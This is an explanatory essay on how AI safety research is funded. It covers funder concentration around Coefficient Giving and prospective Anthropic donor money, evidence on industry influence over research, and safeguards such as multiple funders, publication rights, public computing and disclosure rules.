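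Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares this to a market with only one buyer. His test is whether another funder could take over most of a grantee's budget if the main one left. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, so the foundation can influence a plan without saying anything. Lewars advises donors and runs a fund, and he warns readers that he has an interest in persuading them to spread their money. He may overstate the imbalance when he writes that Coefficient Giving outspends almost every other AI safety funder at least tenfold. The *ai safety funder bulletin* forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, and its method gives about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

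Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications. According to a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it closed an open call for proposals in 2026 because it was short of staff and wanted to spend more time starting projects it had thought of itself. Academics therefore have fewer ways to propose ideas that the foundation has not already considered.

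Several of the largest funders have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. They do not agree about everything. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours speed limits and off-switches for AI, which a donor who wants companies to keep building would probably oppose. But Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's largest donor, are both financing a new fund called Lightcone Commons.

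People also move between funders and the companies whose products grantees study. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president. He now works at Anthropic on its responsible scaling policy, the company's safety rules for more advanced models (Fortune, 2025). Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must list relatives, close friends and former employers who might benefit. The foundation's lawyers then recommend a remedy, which may be only telling the other decision-makers or taking the person off the grant. Outsiders generally can't see these disclosures. The foundation stopped publishing them with its grants in August 2017, partly to protect people's privacy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. The foundation argues that excluding everyone with a personal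 connection would mean missing some of its best grants. That is plausible in such a small field, but it could still publish the connections.

The next large source of foundation money may be Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put these pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the valuation had reached $965 billion by June, which would make the pledges worth about $96 billion if the founders' stakes had not shrunk.

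Some of this money could go to the organisations that check Anthropic's models. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible outside reviewers. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from companies. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that several other safety organisations had no published policy on such donations.

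*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that most donors from Anthropic will end up supporting similar work, even though the company's employees do not all think alike and drug company staff donate to the drug industry's critics. It considers this objection and replies that the donors will share friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. The prediction can be tested against their future grants.

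### How much company money changes research

Companies directly fund a minority of published AI research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined the funding statements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. Companies funded 10 per cent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. The company share rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent by 2022. The company figures are probably too low, because company employees seldom declare their salaries as funding. The data also end in 2022, before the chatbot boom.

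Company-funded papers have more influence than their number suggests. Gnewuch and colleagues classed 12 per cent of them as highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, in safety and reliability research on generative AI, five companies' papers had more citations in total than those of six leading universities. Companies may do more useful work because they have better models and more computing power, so the citations are not evidence of bias.

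The best evidence on bias comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Papers on why people share false news were more likely than others to have these ties, and papers on how the platforms work were less likely. That pattern would suit a company that wanted the public to blame users instead of its product.

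The same worry applies to AI safety, where a company might prefer research on malicious users to research on whether it should have built the system. The field has moved in roughly that direction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 per cent, and agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, fell from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent. But the paper did not examine funding, and the change followed the spread of chatbots, which researchers had good reason to study regardless of who paid for the work.

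A tie to a company does not by itself show bias. The 49 per cent includes people whose only link was writing a paper with a company employee, perhaps on another subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accept that they cannot tell whether company money changes scientists' interests or goes to scientists whose interests already suited the company.

The second possibility would clear the scientists of wrongdoing, but the field could still be distorted. Suppose 100 teams each publish one paper on whether a type of model is dangerous. Half use a method that finds a problem 60 per cent of the time, and half use one that finds it 20 per cent of the time, so 40 of the 100 papers report a problem. A company then funds only the second group, tripling its output. Now 60 of 200 papers, or 30 per cent, report a problem, although no scientist has changed a method or hidden a result. Something similar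 happened in heart research, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe. A government or a foundation could distort a field in the same way.

### Protection from a hostile funder or a closed programme

Researchers and universities have several ways to protect themselves, which work differently against a funder who dislikes a result and one who ends a whole programme:

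| Protection | If the funder dislikes a result | If the funder ends the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent funders | Strong, if the others think differently | Strong, if the others have enough money |
| Selection by peers | Helps with the next grant | None |
| Money committed for years | Puts off the loss | Depends on who holds the money |
| Contractual right to publish | Protects the paper | Protects only finished work |
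| Public computing | Lets the tests continue | Good, unless the same government pays for both |
| University reserves | Good for one or two groups | Poor if many groups lose money together |
| Disclosure | Makes pressure easier to see | None |

Having several funders helps only if they make different decisions. If a project has a 30 per cent chance with each of three funders who judge independently, its chance of getting money from at least one is 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). If all three always make the same decision, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Britain's Alignment Project combines money from governments, companies and foundations, so it could probably survive losing one contributor. But a team it turns down has fewer separate funders left to try.

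Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group sets that limit at half, each new dollar from someone else lets it accept another from its main funder. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a body to watch for signs that AI systems are escaping control, goes further. It recommends that the body take foundation money with no link to the companies it observes, and support from several governments, because foundations close to one government can also attach conditions.

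If any one funder can pay for a project, having more funders also raises the risk that a harmful project goes ahead, because only the most optimistic funder has to support it. Lewars takes this risk seriously and proposes having a handful of large funders who share their assessments of projects. That would reduce the risk, although funders who talk to each other constantly may also come to agree about what to reject.

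When peers choose which projects to fund, the decision is taken away from people whom the results could embarrass. The NSF's 2023 safety programme used peer selection to keep Open Philanthropy, which supplied a quarter of the money, from choosing projects. This protection is weaker when the peers depend on the same funder. In the social media study, 34 per cent of academic editors and about 30 per cent of named reviewers had recent company ties. AI safety has so few large funders that a panel with no ties to any of them would be hard to assemble. Peers also cannot approve work on a subject if the funder no longer invites proposals on it.

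### Promises about time and publication

A multi-year funding commitment gives researchers little security if the funder can break it, as US agencies did in 2025. Researchers are safer if the university receives the full amount at the start, but the funder can then make fewer grants that year and finds it harder to stop a failing project.

Grant money is not completely safe even once it has been paid. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, grantees of its Future Fund had to return money, according to Transformer. That case involved fraud, and grantees would not normally have to return money because an honest funder changed its mind.

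A contract that gives researchers the right to publish usually lets the sponsor read a paper for a fixed time and remove the sponsor's confidential information, but not veto the findings. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, lacked this right when a drug company paid her to compare its thyroid drug with competing drugs. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and she found that the drugs worked equally well. In 1995 she withdrew the paper from a medical journal after the company threatened to sue, and it did not appear until 1997.

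Universities that follow Stanford's approach to fundamental research would refuse a contract that made publication depend on the sponsor's approval, and the British government's sample agreement for alignment grants does not require such approval. But a clause protecting the right to publish doesn't oblige a company to keep its model available so that others can repeat the test, or oblige any sponsor to fund the next study.

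### Computers and reserves

Public computing lets academics run experiments without asking an AI company for credits. In January 2024 the NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers can apply for time on government and commercial machines. Public computing works best with models that anyone can download, because a company cannot withdraw a copy the researcher already has. It doesn't give researchers access to a company's unreleased models. The pilot is also not fully independent of AI companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others contributed to it. The government could stop paying for the computers, just as it can end a grant.

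Computers alone would not give academics a company's records of how people use its products. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggests that non-profit organisations could pass such data to academics under independent ethical oversight, while giving the company no say in the research questions. But in Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Meta's data, researchers waited almost two years, and they had produced several papers before anyone discovered that many users were missing from the data.

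A university can use its reserves to pay salaries while a group looks for another funder. Duke did this on a small scale when DARPA stopped paying for the history of Strategic Computing. If an alignment group costs $500,000 a year, a $5 million reserve could support it for ten years, or ten such groups for one year. Reserves therefore run out quickly when the government freezes funding to a whole university. In May 2025 Harvard set aside $250 million for research that had lost federal support, more than most universities could afford. This was about a ninth of the $2.2 billion in grants the government had frozen, though those grants would have run for several years.

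### Disclosure in alignment research

Many journals already ask authors to declare competing interests, but authors often don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than half of the social media papers with company ties disclosed them. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such ties. The researchers think most authors consider the ties irrelevant. AI policy has the same problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that an influential policy proposal had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed positions at companies, including a vice president at Meta.

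*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter rules for alignment papers. Authors would disclose all their funding, any relevant conflicts of interest, and any special access to models, data or computing that an outsider trying to repeat the work would lack. The rule on access is the most useful addition, because a researcher may receive no money from a company and still depend on it for every experiment.

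Navaie's rules would let authors publish everything, remove dangerous details, share those details only with approved checkers, or release them later, but authors would have to say what they had withheld and why. Papers with higher stakes would have to meet more of the rules. An early theoretical paper would need little more than a statement of conflicts of interest and clear labels on its conjectures, while a paper that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet nearly every rule.

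In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none whose central claim had been independently tested, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, if few people check results, readers have to rely more on the authors, and it matters more who paid them.

Disclosure does not tell readers how much to discount a result. It also requires a paper, and a study that a funder stops halfway may never produce one. Navaie proposes that researchers publicly register their plans before they start, which would leave a record of the unpublished study. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that a company that holds the data can look at the results privately before it agrees to register anything.
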